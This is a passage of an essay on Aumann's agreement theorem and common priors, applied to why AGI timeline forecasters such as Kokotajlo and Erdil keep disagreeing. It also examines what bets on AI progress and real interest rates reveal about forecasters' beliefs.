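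The same difficulty arises with possibilities that neither side has thought of. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the chance of AGI by 2035 is 60% if one of the known accounts of AI progress is right, and 20% if the truth is something nobody has considered. Ana gives the unconsidered possibilities 10%, so her overall probability is 56%. Ben gives them 40%, so his is 44%. They differ by 12 points without disagreeing about any argument that either could state. Erdil's remark that each solved problem in AI has tended to uncover another can be read as a case for giving unconsidered possibilities a high probability. Kokotajlo could answer that AI has often overcome supposed obstacles faster than expected. Both arguments rely on past cases, and neither determines how high that probability should be.

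Conclusions that someone has not yet drawn from known facts are easier to deal with. A person might know every figure that goes into the AI Futures Project's uplift forecast without having calculated the date they imply. Strictly, an ideal reasoner would already know the answer. Cowen and Hanson reply that the theory can include "impossible possible states", in which the calculation comes out differently. Before doing the calculation, Ana treats its answer like a card she hasn't seen. Ben has done it, so she can learn the answer from his probability, as she could with any other private evidence. He can also show her his working.

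Limited computing power would also leave a different pattern from the one on record. If Kokotajlo and Erdil differed because each had made slips in a hard calculation, each should treat the other's answer as another attempt at the same calculation and move towards it. Erdil would then be unlikely to have stayed on the same side of Kokotajlo since 2023. Limited computing power does explain why forecasters start with different numbers and make mistakes, but not why they still differ after hearing each other. The omissions that most excuse them are the missing starting probabilities for hypotheses that are new or that nobody has thought of, and no amount of calculation can supply those.

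## Do forecasters share a prior, and should they?

A person's prior includes the starting probabilities that no calculation can supply. As Ana and Ben's first example showed, when two people agree on how strongly evidence counts, it never changes the ratio of their odds, but it can widen or narrow the gap between their percentages. Suppose Ana starts with a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 and Ben with 10%. A series of reports appears, and both think each one is five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it is not.

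| Reports so far | Ana | Ben | Gap | Ana's odds ÷ Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 40 points | 9 |
| One | 83% | 36% | 48 points | 9 |
| Two | 96% | 74% | 23 points | 9 |
| Three | 99% | 93% | 6 points | 9 |

The first report widens the gap between them. When two people's odds differ by a factor of 9, the gap can reach 50 points, with one at 75% and the other at 25%, and it closes only when the evidence is overwhelming. Three reports multiply the odds by 125, enough to make even Ben nearly sure. If the reports conflict, the gap need not close. One report in favour and an equally strong one against return Ana to 50% and Ben to 10%. Erdil described the evidence on AGI as similarly mixed. Two people could follow the same news for years, update correctly each time and still disagree as much as they did at the start.

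Kokotajlo's odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029 are at least four times Erdil's. If their priors already differed by that factor, the disagreement doesn't imply that either of them made an error.

### How far apart must the priors be?

Most of Aumann's proof still works when the priors differ. Let M again be the set of states that is common knowledge. If Ana's posterior for an event is common knowledge, the averaging step shows that it equals the probability her own prior gives the event within M. The same is true of Ben's posterior and his prior. Only the last step fails, because it needs these two probabilities to be equal, and different priors may give different probabilities.

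Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors*, turned this into a limit on disagreement. For two people, his "prior distance" is the share of probability that must move to turn one prior into the other. If Ana gives three possible futures 50%, 30% and 20%, and Ben gives them 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is 20 points, because moving 20 points from the first future to the third turns her prior into his. Moving 20 points can't change any event's probability by more than 20 points. So if the priors are a distance δ apart, posteriors that are common knowledge differ by at most δ. When δ is zero, this is Aumann's theorem. Some economists had defended the common prior by arguing that almost anything could happen without it, but Hellman showed that a small departure from it permits only a small disagreement.

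The relevant priors are the closest pair that would have led to people's present beliefs, not the ones they actually started from. Hellman gives an example that works as another card game, with eight cards. Ana starts by giving cards 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and cards 7 and 8 1/6 each, so she thinks the card is 56% likely to be above 4. Ben starts by giving cards 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each and cards 5 to 8 3/16 each, so he thinks this is 75% likely. The dealer then tells Ana which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the card, and tells Ben whether it is above 4.

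Each of them now thinks all the cards in their own cell are equally likely. They would have the same beliefs if both had started by giving every card a probability of 1/8, so their prior distance is zero and they can't have common knowledge of different posteriors for any event. Their priors differed only about which cell each would end up in, and each has since learned their own cell.

Similarly, differences between forecasters may matter only when they concern questions that are still open. Two people who disagreed in 2015 about whether a language model would ever write good software have since seen the answer. That disagreement need not separate their AGI timelines today, provided they agree about what follows from the answer.

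Hellman also proved that the prior distance never grows as people learn more. A particular piece of news can still push two people apart, as in the table above. This is consistent with his result because he measures the distance over everything that might happen, including the cases in which no report appears and Ana and Ben end up closer than they started.

The theorem does not require people to share a prior about everything. A reader commenting on Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* noted that a new computer-checked proof assumes only that both people give the event the same probability within M. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, proved a version that replaces the common prior with "local consistency". Ana and Ben must hold the same probabilities given the narrowest body of information that both could have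 about the actual situation, but they may differ elsewhere. They must also be certain of their own probabilities and treat whatever they are certain of as information.

Under this weaker condition, the theorem still applies to Kokotajlo and Erdil even if they differ about history, economics and the size of the universe. It fails to apply only if they differ about what the public record implies for AGI, which is what they argue about.

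Unless something forces rational people to share a prior, we should expect their priors to differ at least slightly. *How Common Are Common Priors?*, by Hellman and Samet, examines how often arbitrary posteriors could have come from a common prior. Posteriors that could have are rare, and almost any small change to them rules out a common prior, except where the partitions are so fine that any further split would break up what is common knowledge. In the earlier nine-card game, for example, Ana and Ben can both be unable to tell card 1 from card 2. If she thinks the two equally likely and he thinks card 1 slightly likelier, no single prior fits them both. Similarly, nothing two forecasters know lets them tell whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2040, so a common prior would require them to give the same odds between those dates, and between every other pair of futures that both consider open.

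### Where a prior enters a timeline forecast

The August 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues shows how much a date can depend on such choices. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20, which led to spring 2028. Surveys and experiments provide evidence about those three numbers, but much less about the assumption that uplift minus one grows exponentially.

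If uplift keeps rising at its present speed, about 0.14 a month under Kokotajlo's settings, the remaining rise of 18 takes 130 months and the date moves from spring 2028 to mid-2037. The data so far can hardly distinguish this straight line from exponential growth. After 5 months, exponential growth gives an uplift of 3.0 and the straight line gives 2.7, and companies' surveys of their own programmers are not precise enough to tell these apart. After 10 months the figures are 5.0 and 3.4, which a good survey might distinguish. A straight line is a crude alternative, but many curves lie between the two, and for now a forecaster's choice among them depends largely on their prior. That part of the disagreement ought to shrink within a year or so.

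A forecaster also has to decide how far to trust the model as a whole. Halstead cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. One way to get 60% is to assume the chance is 70% if the model is roughly right and 30% if it leaves out something important, and to put 75% weight on the model being roughly right. Someone who put 50% weight on that would get 50% from the same output. Neither forecaster could find out which weight to use by running the model again.

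The choice of comparison cases, or reference class, can matter even more. Barnett and Erdil disagreed about this choice when they drew opposite lessons from AI's past successes. In an invented example, Ana groups the present weaknesses of AI agents with eight earlier weaknesses, seven of which AI overcame within five years. Ben groups them with eight past promises to automate a whole kind of work, one of which came true on time. Laplace's rule of succession, the (h + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of Aumann's coin example, gives Ana 80% and Ben 20%. They could check each other's lists, agree about all sixteen cases and remain 60 points apart, because how the cases turned out doesn't determine which list AGI belongs on.

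### Must rational people share a prior?

Harsanyi brought the common prior into economics in the late 1960s, in his work on games whose players have different information, and economists still call it the Harsanyi doctrine. Lederman quotes Aumann's later statement of the idea, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". The argument is that if two people reason perfectly and have exactly the same information, nothing is left to explain why one of them says 50% and the other 10%. The difference would have to be an unexplained fact about the two people, which is not evidence about AGI.

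Aumann did not always assume a common prior. He told Berk and van Binsbergen (2022), on their podcast *All Else Equal*, that his theorem grew out of a paper from the early 1970s in which players have different priors. In that paper, two players base their moves on an event such as a presidential election, to which they give different probabilities, and both expect to come out ahead. Aumann then asked himself whether people could hold different probabilities and know that they did. While talking to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn at Stanford, he concluded that they could not, and he said that this part of the earlier paper "became empty". But that is true only if the players share a prior, since players with different priors can know that they disagree and both still expect to gain. His remark shows how natural the common-prior assumption had become to him.

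When asked why people disagree so much in practice, Aumann said that they pursue different goals and pick out of the available data whatever fits the view they already have, so more data can produce more disagreement. He did not mention priors. Van Binsbergen then described what he took to be Aumann's view, that people are born with no picture of the world and their experiences determine their probabilities, and asked whether some experiences can't be communicated. Aumann answered that this would not matter, because people need to exchange only their probabilities, and each can infer that the other's probability is based on something. On this view, a forecaster's years inside an AI company are information like any other, even if they are hard to put into words, and don't justify a lasting disagreement.

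In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris reviewed the usual arguments for the assumption and found none showing that rationality requires it. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, a person's probabilities and tastes both come from their own preferences. The theory requires the probabilities to fit together and to change by Bayes' rule, but it does not fix where they start. Economists accept that one rational person likes tea and another coffee, so anyone who wants everyone to start with the same probabilities needs to explain why probabilities should be treated differently from tastes.

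In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul objected that the prior may not describe anything. There was never a time when Kokotajlo and Erdil had no information and held probabilities over every possible course of events. They have only their present beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and a theorist works backwards from these to a prior. As Lipman (2003) puts it, the other possible worlds in such models are "fictitious constructs" that help us understand the actual one, and the prior that goes with them is not unique. If nobody ever held the prior, it is hard to see why rationality should require two people to share it.

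Defenders of the assumption can partly answer this objection, because a common prior has consequences in the present. Two people have a common prior exactly when there is no bet that both would always expect to win, so the assumption means something even if nobody ever held that prior. But I don't think Harsanyi or Aumann showed that reason requires a common prior. The view that rational people can have different priors has an awkward consequence too. If Ana's 50% and Ben's 10% are just their priors, neither can tell the other that they have weighed the evidence badly, yet AGI forecasters often tell each other this and seem to mean it.

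### Two astronomers and the origin of their priors

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued against the permissive view without assuming that rational people must share a prior. He asked what a person with an unusual prior must believe about how they got it. Ordinary models can't address this question because they treat everyone's prior as common knowledge. Hanson therefore built a larger model in which each state specifies both what the world is like and which prior each person received. A person's "pre-prior" is their set of probabilities over these larger states. It describes what they would consider reasonable to believe before learning which prior each person received, and different people may have different pre-priors.

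He then imposed one condition, which he calls pre-rationality. If a person starts from their pre-prior and learns who received which prior, the result must be the prior they actually have. In symbols, with q for Ana's pre-prior and p for her prior,

q(E given that Ana received p and Ben received his prior) = p(E) for every event E.

Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who know the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose Ana's prior gives an infinite universe a probability of 80% and Ben's gives it 30% (these numbers are not Hanson's).

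1. Ana considers the case in which nature had switched their priors, so that she started at 30% and Ben at 80%.
2. By pre-rationality, her pre-prior must give an infinite universe 80% if she learns that the priors fell as they did, and 30% if she learns that they fell the other way round.
3. Suppose she thinks that the switch was equally likely whatever the size of the universe. Learning whether it happened would then tell her nothing about the size, and her pre-prior would have to give the same figure in both cases.
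4. But 80% is not 30%. She must therefore believe that the size of the universe affected which of them received which prior.

If she thinks the actual and switched assignments are equally likely overall, Bayes' rule determines how strong a connection she must believe in.

| In Ana's pre-prior | If the universe is infinite | If it is finite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she starts at 80% and Ben at 30% | 73% | 22% |
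| Chance that she starts at 30% and Ben at 80% | 27% | 78% |

By the same argument, Ben must believe the reverse, that an infinite universe would probably have given him the 80% prior. Each must believe that the process that produced their own prior tracked the truth, and that the other's prior adds no information once they know their own. Two people who agree closely enough about where priors come from can't both believe this, so they must have the same prior.

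The usual scientific accounts of how people come to differ don't support either astronomer's prior. If a gene makes some people optimistic, siblings inherit it at random under Mendel's rules, so nobody is more likely to get it because optimism happens to be correct. Children also pick up attitudes from adults, and some may be better at picking out the sound ones. But Hanson counts what they learn this way as information, which belongs in the posterior and which others can take into account. He compares an odd prior to a strong conviction that fleas sing. Someone who discovered that an experimenter had put that conviction into their brain would have good reason to drop it.

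By this argument, an AGI forecaster has to explain why their starting attitude to technological change should match the real difficulty of building AGI better than someone else's. Experience such as ten years of training neural networks counts as information, which should move the other person once they know of it. The remaining differences come from temperament, or from the ideas in fashion where the forecaster first took an interest in AI. To keep a different prior on that basis, the forecaster needs what Cowen and Hanson call a self-favouring prior.

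### Replies to Hanson

Aaronson takes this argument seriously but rejects its conclusion. He traces the causes of a difference in priors backwards. If a teacher or a friend made Ana's prior differ from Ben's, then Ana and Ben had the same prior before that influence, and the influence counts as an experience. Tracing the causes further back leads to their genes, and he asks how much confidence an opinion deserves if other genes would have produced the opposite one. He still calls the common prior assumption "fundamentally misguided", for two reasons.

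One objection to the common prior assumption is that it requires a person's present beliefs to be the ones they had at two months old, updated only by conditioning on evidence. Aaronson doubts that the infant is the same reasoner in the relevant sense. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly set a five-year-old's prior over religions, so the child is not updating an existing one.

His other reason is that nothing seems able to determine what the common prior would be. Shared human genes can't, because a prior over everything has to cover the possibility of being a five-legged extraterrestrial, who would then have an equal claim to the same prior. Mathematics might, for instance by assigning higher probability to sequences of experiences that shorter computer programs can generate. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and the choice of language would still be arbitrary.

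Aaronson proposes instead that a prior is part of who someone is. Shakespeare's Julius Caesar dismisses the omens and goes out on the Ides of March. Aaronson interprets this as Caesar choosing a low prior probability of being killed, because a Caesar who chose a high one would be someone else. He denies that this makes every prior rational, but questions whether there must be exactly one rational prior. He answers Hanson that Ana can calculate what she would expect under Ben's prior without wanting to expect it.

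The example is odd, since Caesar is murdered that day. It shows that people do hold beliefs in this way, but an AGI forecaster would hardly defend a date by saying that a different date would make them a different person. In his 2015 talk, Aaronson gives Hanson's side more weight. He explains that one can treat having been born as oneself as one more fact to condition on, which turns every difference between people into a difference in information. He recommends asking whether one would still defend an opinion if born as someone else.

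*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* (Demski 2018) recounts a thought experiment by the cryptographer Wei Dai about Hanson's pre-rationality condition. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that other coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot learns how its belief was chosen and knows that the programmer's coin has no connection with the others, so no sensible pre-prior can satisfy Hanson's condition. Yet if it was assigned two-thirds, it breaks no law of probability by keeping that belief. Wei Dai complained that Hanson says nothing about what such a robot should do next.

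The LessWrong post *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* (2020) describes a variation closer to forecasting. A drunk programmer sets an AI's "optimism" parameter by hitting number keys at random. The AI learns to predict whatever it can check, but the parameter still skews its opinion of everything it can't. Forecasters likewise can't check when AGI will arrive until it does.

Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with a robot that keeps its two-thirds. If two people discover that their beliefs differ only because of genetic chance, he thinks it reasonable for them to do something like averaging. He imagines a robot that is sometimes damaged by cosmic rays and repairs its beliefs when it finds evidence of a hit. But he has no general account of how such a repair should work, and he doubts that a condition on pre-priors can constrain agents that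 don't have any.

The missing procedure matters in practice because different ways of averaging give different answers. The ordinary average of Ana's 50% and Ben's 10% is 30%, but the geometric mean of their odds, 1:1 and 1:9, is 1:3, or 25%. Hanson replied to Wei Dai that rationality is too hard a problem to solve all at once, and that he meant only to add one more constraint to the list. That is fair, but two forecasters who accept his argument still don't know which probability to adopt.

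Wei Dai raised a further difficulty in *Reflections on Pre-Rationality* (2009). If people should give up beliefs they owe to chance, perhaps they should also give up goals they owe to chance, and few people would accept that. Hanson agreed that people should consider how they came by their preferences, but saw no reason why everyone should have the same ones. Demski finds it reasonable to average beliefs and unreasonable to average values, though he admits the two are not sharply distinct.

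Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, objects to an earlier step in the argument. In Demski's summary, Yudkowsky holds that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, and that no starting point was produced entirely by unbiased steps. Finding bias in the process that produced a person's prior is therefore not enough reason to abandon it, and someone with a strong argument of their own need not give it up because others think the conclusion is crazy.

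Yudkowsky is right that an imperfect origin can't by itself discredit a belief, since every belief has one. A modern astronomer knows that she would have believed in a small universe if she had been born in 1200. Her prior would have been different while the universe stayed the same size, so she fails Hanson's condition, but she has no reason to move towards the medieval view. Hanson has accepted that people in such a position are not pre-rational as he defined it. He said he was disputing only the narrower claim that sane people who regard one another as sane can reasonably have different priors.

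That narrower claim is the one that matters for AGI. Ana can explain why a medieval astronomer's starting point was worse than hers. If she can't explain why Ben's is worse too, Yudkowsky's point is as good a defense of his prior as of hers.

### Can forecasters state each other's conclusions?

Cowen and Hanson point out that the differing-priors explanation can be tested, because ideal Bayesians would foresee any disagreement that comes from their priors. In the standard theory, priors are common knowledge, so Ana knows Ben's prior and can work out how he will respond to any piece of evidence. Before the first report appears, she can tell him that it will move him to 36%, and he can tell her that it will move her to 83%. If either is surprised by the other's response to evidence they have both seen, the cause must be something other than their priors, such as private information, a misunderstanding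 or a probability that one of them had never settled on.

AGI forecasters pass a loose version of this test. Anyone who follows the subject can predict that Kokotajlo's next date will be earlier than Erdil's. In the adversarial collaboration, any concerned participant could have predicted that every skeptic's final estimate would be lower than the concerned participant's own initial estimate. Hanson's theorem rules out such predictions for people with a common prior, but they are expected when priors differ. The two camps could also restate each other's arguments accurately, as they should if they differ only in their priors.

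In a stricter version of the test, forecasters must estimate each other's numbers. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did worse on this, since those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of the risk. If their disagreement had come only from priors that everyone knew, the errors would not have been skewed in one direction.

For the adversarial collaboration's best crux, Blake, the skeptic, and Yael, the concerned participant, each stated what they would conclude if evaluators found that leading AI systems can survive on their own in the wild. The finding would multiply Blake's odds of catastrophe by 1.1 and Yael's by almost 1.5, raising the ratio between their odds from about 150 to about 200. They therefore disagree about the weight of the evidence as well as the starting point, unlike Ana and Ben, whose ratio stayed at 9. A prior can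 include both kinds of difference. Once both sides have written down their figures, each can foresee what the other will conclude, if both keep to what they wrote.

Forecasters who publish a model let readers predict part of how they will respond to new evidence. Under the AI Futures Project's August model, the speed-up that its forecasters inferred in November was very unlikely, so a reader could have worked out in advance that such a finding would be strong evidence against the model. But the reader could not have worked out the new dates, because the forecasters adjust their results by hand. Even the forecasters themselves reached different probabilities from the same model and data.

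Kokotajlo and Erdil could easily test directly whether differing priors explain their disagreement. Before METR next publishes an estimate of how fast AI research is accelerating, each could write down the probability he would give to an intelligence explosion under a few possible results, and the probability he expects the other to give. If the predictions matched, differing priors would be enough to explain the gap, and the two would have only the origins of those priors left to argue about. If Kokotajlo missed Erdil's figures by 15 points, one of them would know, or believe he knows, something he has not yet managed to tell the other.

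## What do bets on AI progress show?

Two people with different priors can both expect to profit from the same bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing if it doesn't. Ben, who gives this a 10% chance, sells the ticket for 30 cents to Ana, who gives it a 50% chance. Ben expects to pay out 10 cents on average and Ana expects to receive 50, so each expects to gain 20 cents. One person's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both be right. Two people with a common prior would realize this and call the bet off. Bets between AGI forecasters might therefore suggest that their priors differ.

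### Why ideal reasoners turn bets down

The averaging step from Aumann's proof shows why people with a common prior can't agree on such a bet. Let M again be the set of states that is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that Ana expects to gain, she expects to gain in each of her cells within M, and therefore on average over M. The same is true of Ben. But under a common prior his average gain is the negative of hers, so they can't both be positive.

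Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, trade and common knowledge*, proved a stronger result about markets. In a market on AGI, their traders may disagree about how likely AGI is, as long as they agree how likely each piece of evidence would be if AGI arrives and if it does not. Once risk-averse traders of this kind have made every trade that their initial opinions justify, private news never leads them to trade again, because anyone who receives an offer has to consider what the other side knows. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's line about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

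An example from the same paper, with AGI put in place of its abstract event, shows how much reasoning this takes. There are 100 equally likely cases, and each produces one of five secret reports.

| Report | Cases in which AGI arrives | Cases in which it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ana learns only whether the report is in the group 1–2, 3–4 or 5. Ben learns only whether it is in the group 1, 2–3 or 4–5. Someone proposes an even one-dollar bet, which Ana wins if AGI arrives and Ben wins if it does not. The report is number 3. Ana knows that it is 3 or 4, and AGI arrives in 20 of those 30 cases, so she likes the bet. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, and AGI fails to arrive in 20 of those 30 cases, so he likes it too.

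Ana might then ask what she can learn from Ben's acceptance. On his own evidence, he would accept whether the report were 3 or 4, so she learns nothing and accepts. Ben reasons the same way. But if they reason further, they no longer agree to bet. Ben would refuse if he knew the report was 1. So if Ana knew only that it was 1 or 2, his acceptance would mean it was 2, where she loses three times out of four, and she would refuse. By the same reasoning, Ben would refuse if he knew only that it was 4 or 5. His acceptance therefore means the report is 3, which makes the bet a coin toss, and Ana turns it down if she dislikes risk even slightly.

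Two people with a common prior will therefore make this bet if they think about each other only one step deep. Neeman's traders, who suspected each other of carelessness, could bet for a similar reason, so a single accepted bet is weak evidence that two people's priors differ. A bet that both still want after several rounds of offers is better evidence, because each offer conveys information, and with a common prior the process ends with one side refusing (Lehrer and Samet, 2011, *Agreeing to agree*).

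Conversely, if people have no common prior, there is some bet that every one of them always expects to win. The economists Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg reached this result independently, and Samet (1998) later gave a short proof in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*. Suppose Ben gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance after a discouraging hint and 30% after an encouraging one. His prior must be a weighted average of the two, so it lies between 10% and 30%. Ana gets no hint and says 50%, so she and Ben cannot share a prior. Whichever hint he received, Ben would sell a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035 for 40 cents, and Ana would buy it. Samet's proof shows that such a price exists in the general case. The priors consistent with each person's posteriors form a set with no gaps or dents, and a boundary can always be drawn between two such sets if they don't overlap.

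Kokotajlo puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. In theory, both should expect to gain if Erdil sells Kokotajlo a 35-cent ticket that pays $1 if the explosion happens before 2029.

### Bets that people have made

The best-documented bet on AI progress came out of a November 2021 argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), they bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later took as exactly 16%. Instead of money, they staked what Christiano called "1 bit of epistemic credit". One bit is a factor of two, so if Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted both men equally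 would give him twice as much weight as Christiano.

In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to a comment on Christiano's post, a prediction market on the bet then resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed the result.

The stated odds determine how far an AI winning gold should have moved an observer. Someone who started with equal confidence in Yudkowsky's and Christiano's ways of forecasting AI should have ended with 67% on Yudkowsky's. Someone who started with 25% on Yudkowsky's should have moved to 40%. If no AI had won gold, the first observer should have gone only to 48%, because both men expected that outcome. A long run of such bets could show which forecaster's approach is better, but this one provided only weak evidence.

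Even a doubling may be too much. One commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05, since neither man had studied the question in depth. Another pointed out that the bet tested a few hours of thought by each man rather than their whole views of AI. Christiano agreed that neither had a very careful view of the question and that a small update would be reasonable.

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he must have thought a gold medal about twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by then as if it was not. Because he gave a gold medal an 8% chance, a failure to win one would have lowered his 25% only to about 24%.

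The IMO result was a noisy signal of AI progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. Christiano had worried that, with four contests to try, an AI might meet one unusually easy set of problems, so he thought a gold medal was twice as likely as an AI solving the hardest problem.

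In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (April 2022), Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 in response to a post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They listed seven milestones, including an olympiad gold medal, high scores on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a $1 billion training run, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They would bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3:1 in their favour that no more than one would happen by the start of 2030.

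Two people accepted, and one of them staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 terms. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both more than two years before the first deadline.

An observer can learn less from this bet because it shows only whether each person's probability was above or below a threshold. On the 2030 terms, Barnett and Besiroglu should have bet if they thought the chance of two or more milestones was below 75%, and their opponents if they thought it was above. Suppose the two sides' probabilities were 50% and 90%. An observer who had trusted them equally should then put 64% on the winners' forecast. If the probabilities were 70% and 80%, the observer should move only to 53%.

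Commenters added that someone could agree with the original post and still refuse the bet, since a 30% chance of dangerous AI is compatible with many views about dishwashing robots. Barnett replied that he saw a huge gap between passing a handful of benchmarks and transforming the economy. He later judged the bet a bad one even for people with long timelines, because anyone familiar with the benchmarks could have seen that his predictions were poor. He lost largely because he had underestimated progress on particular tests, so his loss is only indirect evidence about AGI.

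Some offers do name AGI. The writer Samo Burja had said he would bet on 20 to 50 years, and *A bet for Samo Burja* responded by offering $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years. Taken literally, those odds make sense only for someone more than 91% sure. But the former machine-learning engineer who made the offer chose the odds to make a small stake interesting, and had already bet far more on short timelines by giving up a well-paid job to work on AI safety.

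### Why many forecasters decline to bet

Ana's expected gain is worth 20 cents to her only if she values a dollar the same whether or not AGI arrives. Many people with short timelines instead expect AGI to kill everyone or to make everyone so rich that a few more dollars hardly matter. If Ana thinks a dollar after AGI will be worth less than about 43% of a dollar without it, she should refuse the ticket at 30 cents even though she still puts the probability at 50%, so refusing to bet doesn't show that she is insincere. If she thinks it will be worth a quarter as much, she should pay at most 20 cents, and someone who inferred her probability from her offers would put it at 20%.

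The delay costs both sides money as well. If the ticket pays at the end of 2035, nine years from now, Ana's expected profit of 67% amounts to about 5.8% a year before inflation. To guarantee payment, Ben has to set aside 70 cents to add to Ana's 30. He expects to get 90 cents back, a return of 2.8% a year. Global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022, so both would do better to buy shares. A critic made the same complaint about Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 terms, which offered the other side at most a 33% return over nearly eight years. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered a series of two-year contracts as an alternative.

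The terms of a bet are also hard to write. Christiano and Yudkowsky were betting on a public contest with a score, and they still differed over the deadline. On the page of the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while he himself meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Bets on AGI itself are much harder to define. For example, one reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer remarked that an AGI might rule every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

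People can avoid disputes over how to settle a bet by betting on a published statistic. In September 2025 Vasco Grilo, who doubts that AI will soon cause human extinction, bet the superforecaster David Manheim $2,000 that American unemployment would be below 8% in 2027. Official figures will settle the bet, but AGI could arrive without raising unemployment to 8%, and an ordinary recession could push it above 8%.

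### Bets that work like loans

Someone who expects a catastrophe that would make money worthless can still bet on it by being paid first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky on these terms, and Yudkowsky will owe him a larger sum if the world has not ended by 2030.

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet between Grilo and Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he must pay Grilo, or an organization Grilo chooses, €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. Grilo calculated that the bet would do better than investing in the stock market if he expected to receive at least 60% of that sum.

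Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 21% a year above inflation, and several commenters asked why he didn't go to a bank. He wouldn't have to repay a bank after the end of the world either, so the cheaper loan is better for him however likely he thinks doom is. The bet benefits both sides only if Colbourn can't borrow elsewhere at a lower rate or gets something other than money from it.

Colbourn's bet seems to have reflected both his limited access to loans and his wish to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, which he said was his main motive. He said that without a stable income he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% and with a risk that the rate would rise. At 10% he would have owed about €14,000. The bet is therefore good evidence of his commitment but poor evidence of the probability he assigned to doom. In the comments he put that probability at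 around 50 or 60%, well below what his original statement suggests.

Trust is another obstacle, because someone who expects the world to end has little reason to keep the money for repayment. The lender could demand security, but a borrower who has to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000 gains nothing he can spend. Colbourn had also heard that a court might not enforce such a contract against a house.

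### What interest rates might reveal

Investors who expect upheaval don't need to find an opponent or define AGI, because they can simply save less. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish built an argument about timelines on this in January 2023. They start from a standard rule for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + σg.

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. People have less reason to save if they expect to become rich or die soon, so lenders demand a higher interest rate. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Unlike share prices, interest rates should rise whether people expect AI to bring abundance or extinction.

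But the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In a March interview, published as the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He said this was still far below what it would be if markets shared the expectations about AI common in San Francisco.

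The 31% rate applies only if investors are certain of explosive growth, and uncertainty makes the test much weaker. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that money will be worthless in 30 years, because everyone is dead or has all they want. That halves the value of a 30-year bond to them, but raises its yearly rate by only about 2.3 percentage points. A 10% chance raises it by 0.35 points. If the same chances applied over 10 years, they would raise the rate on a 10-year bond by about 7 points and 1 point. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't see a 50% chance of such an upheaval within ten years, but poor evidence that they don't see a 10 or 20% chance.

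If investors came to see a 29% chance that money would be worthless within 30 years, rates would rise by about as much as they did, from 1.6% to 2.75%. Halperin attributes the rise in rates since the pandemic mostly to monetary policy, so it doesn't show that investors came to believe this. But when ordinary causes move rates this much, they can easily hide a moderate belief about AGI.

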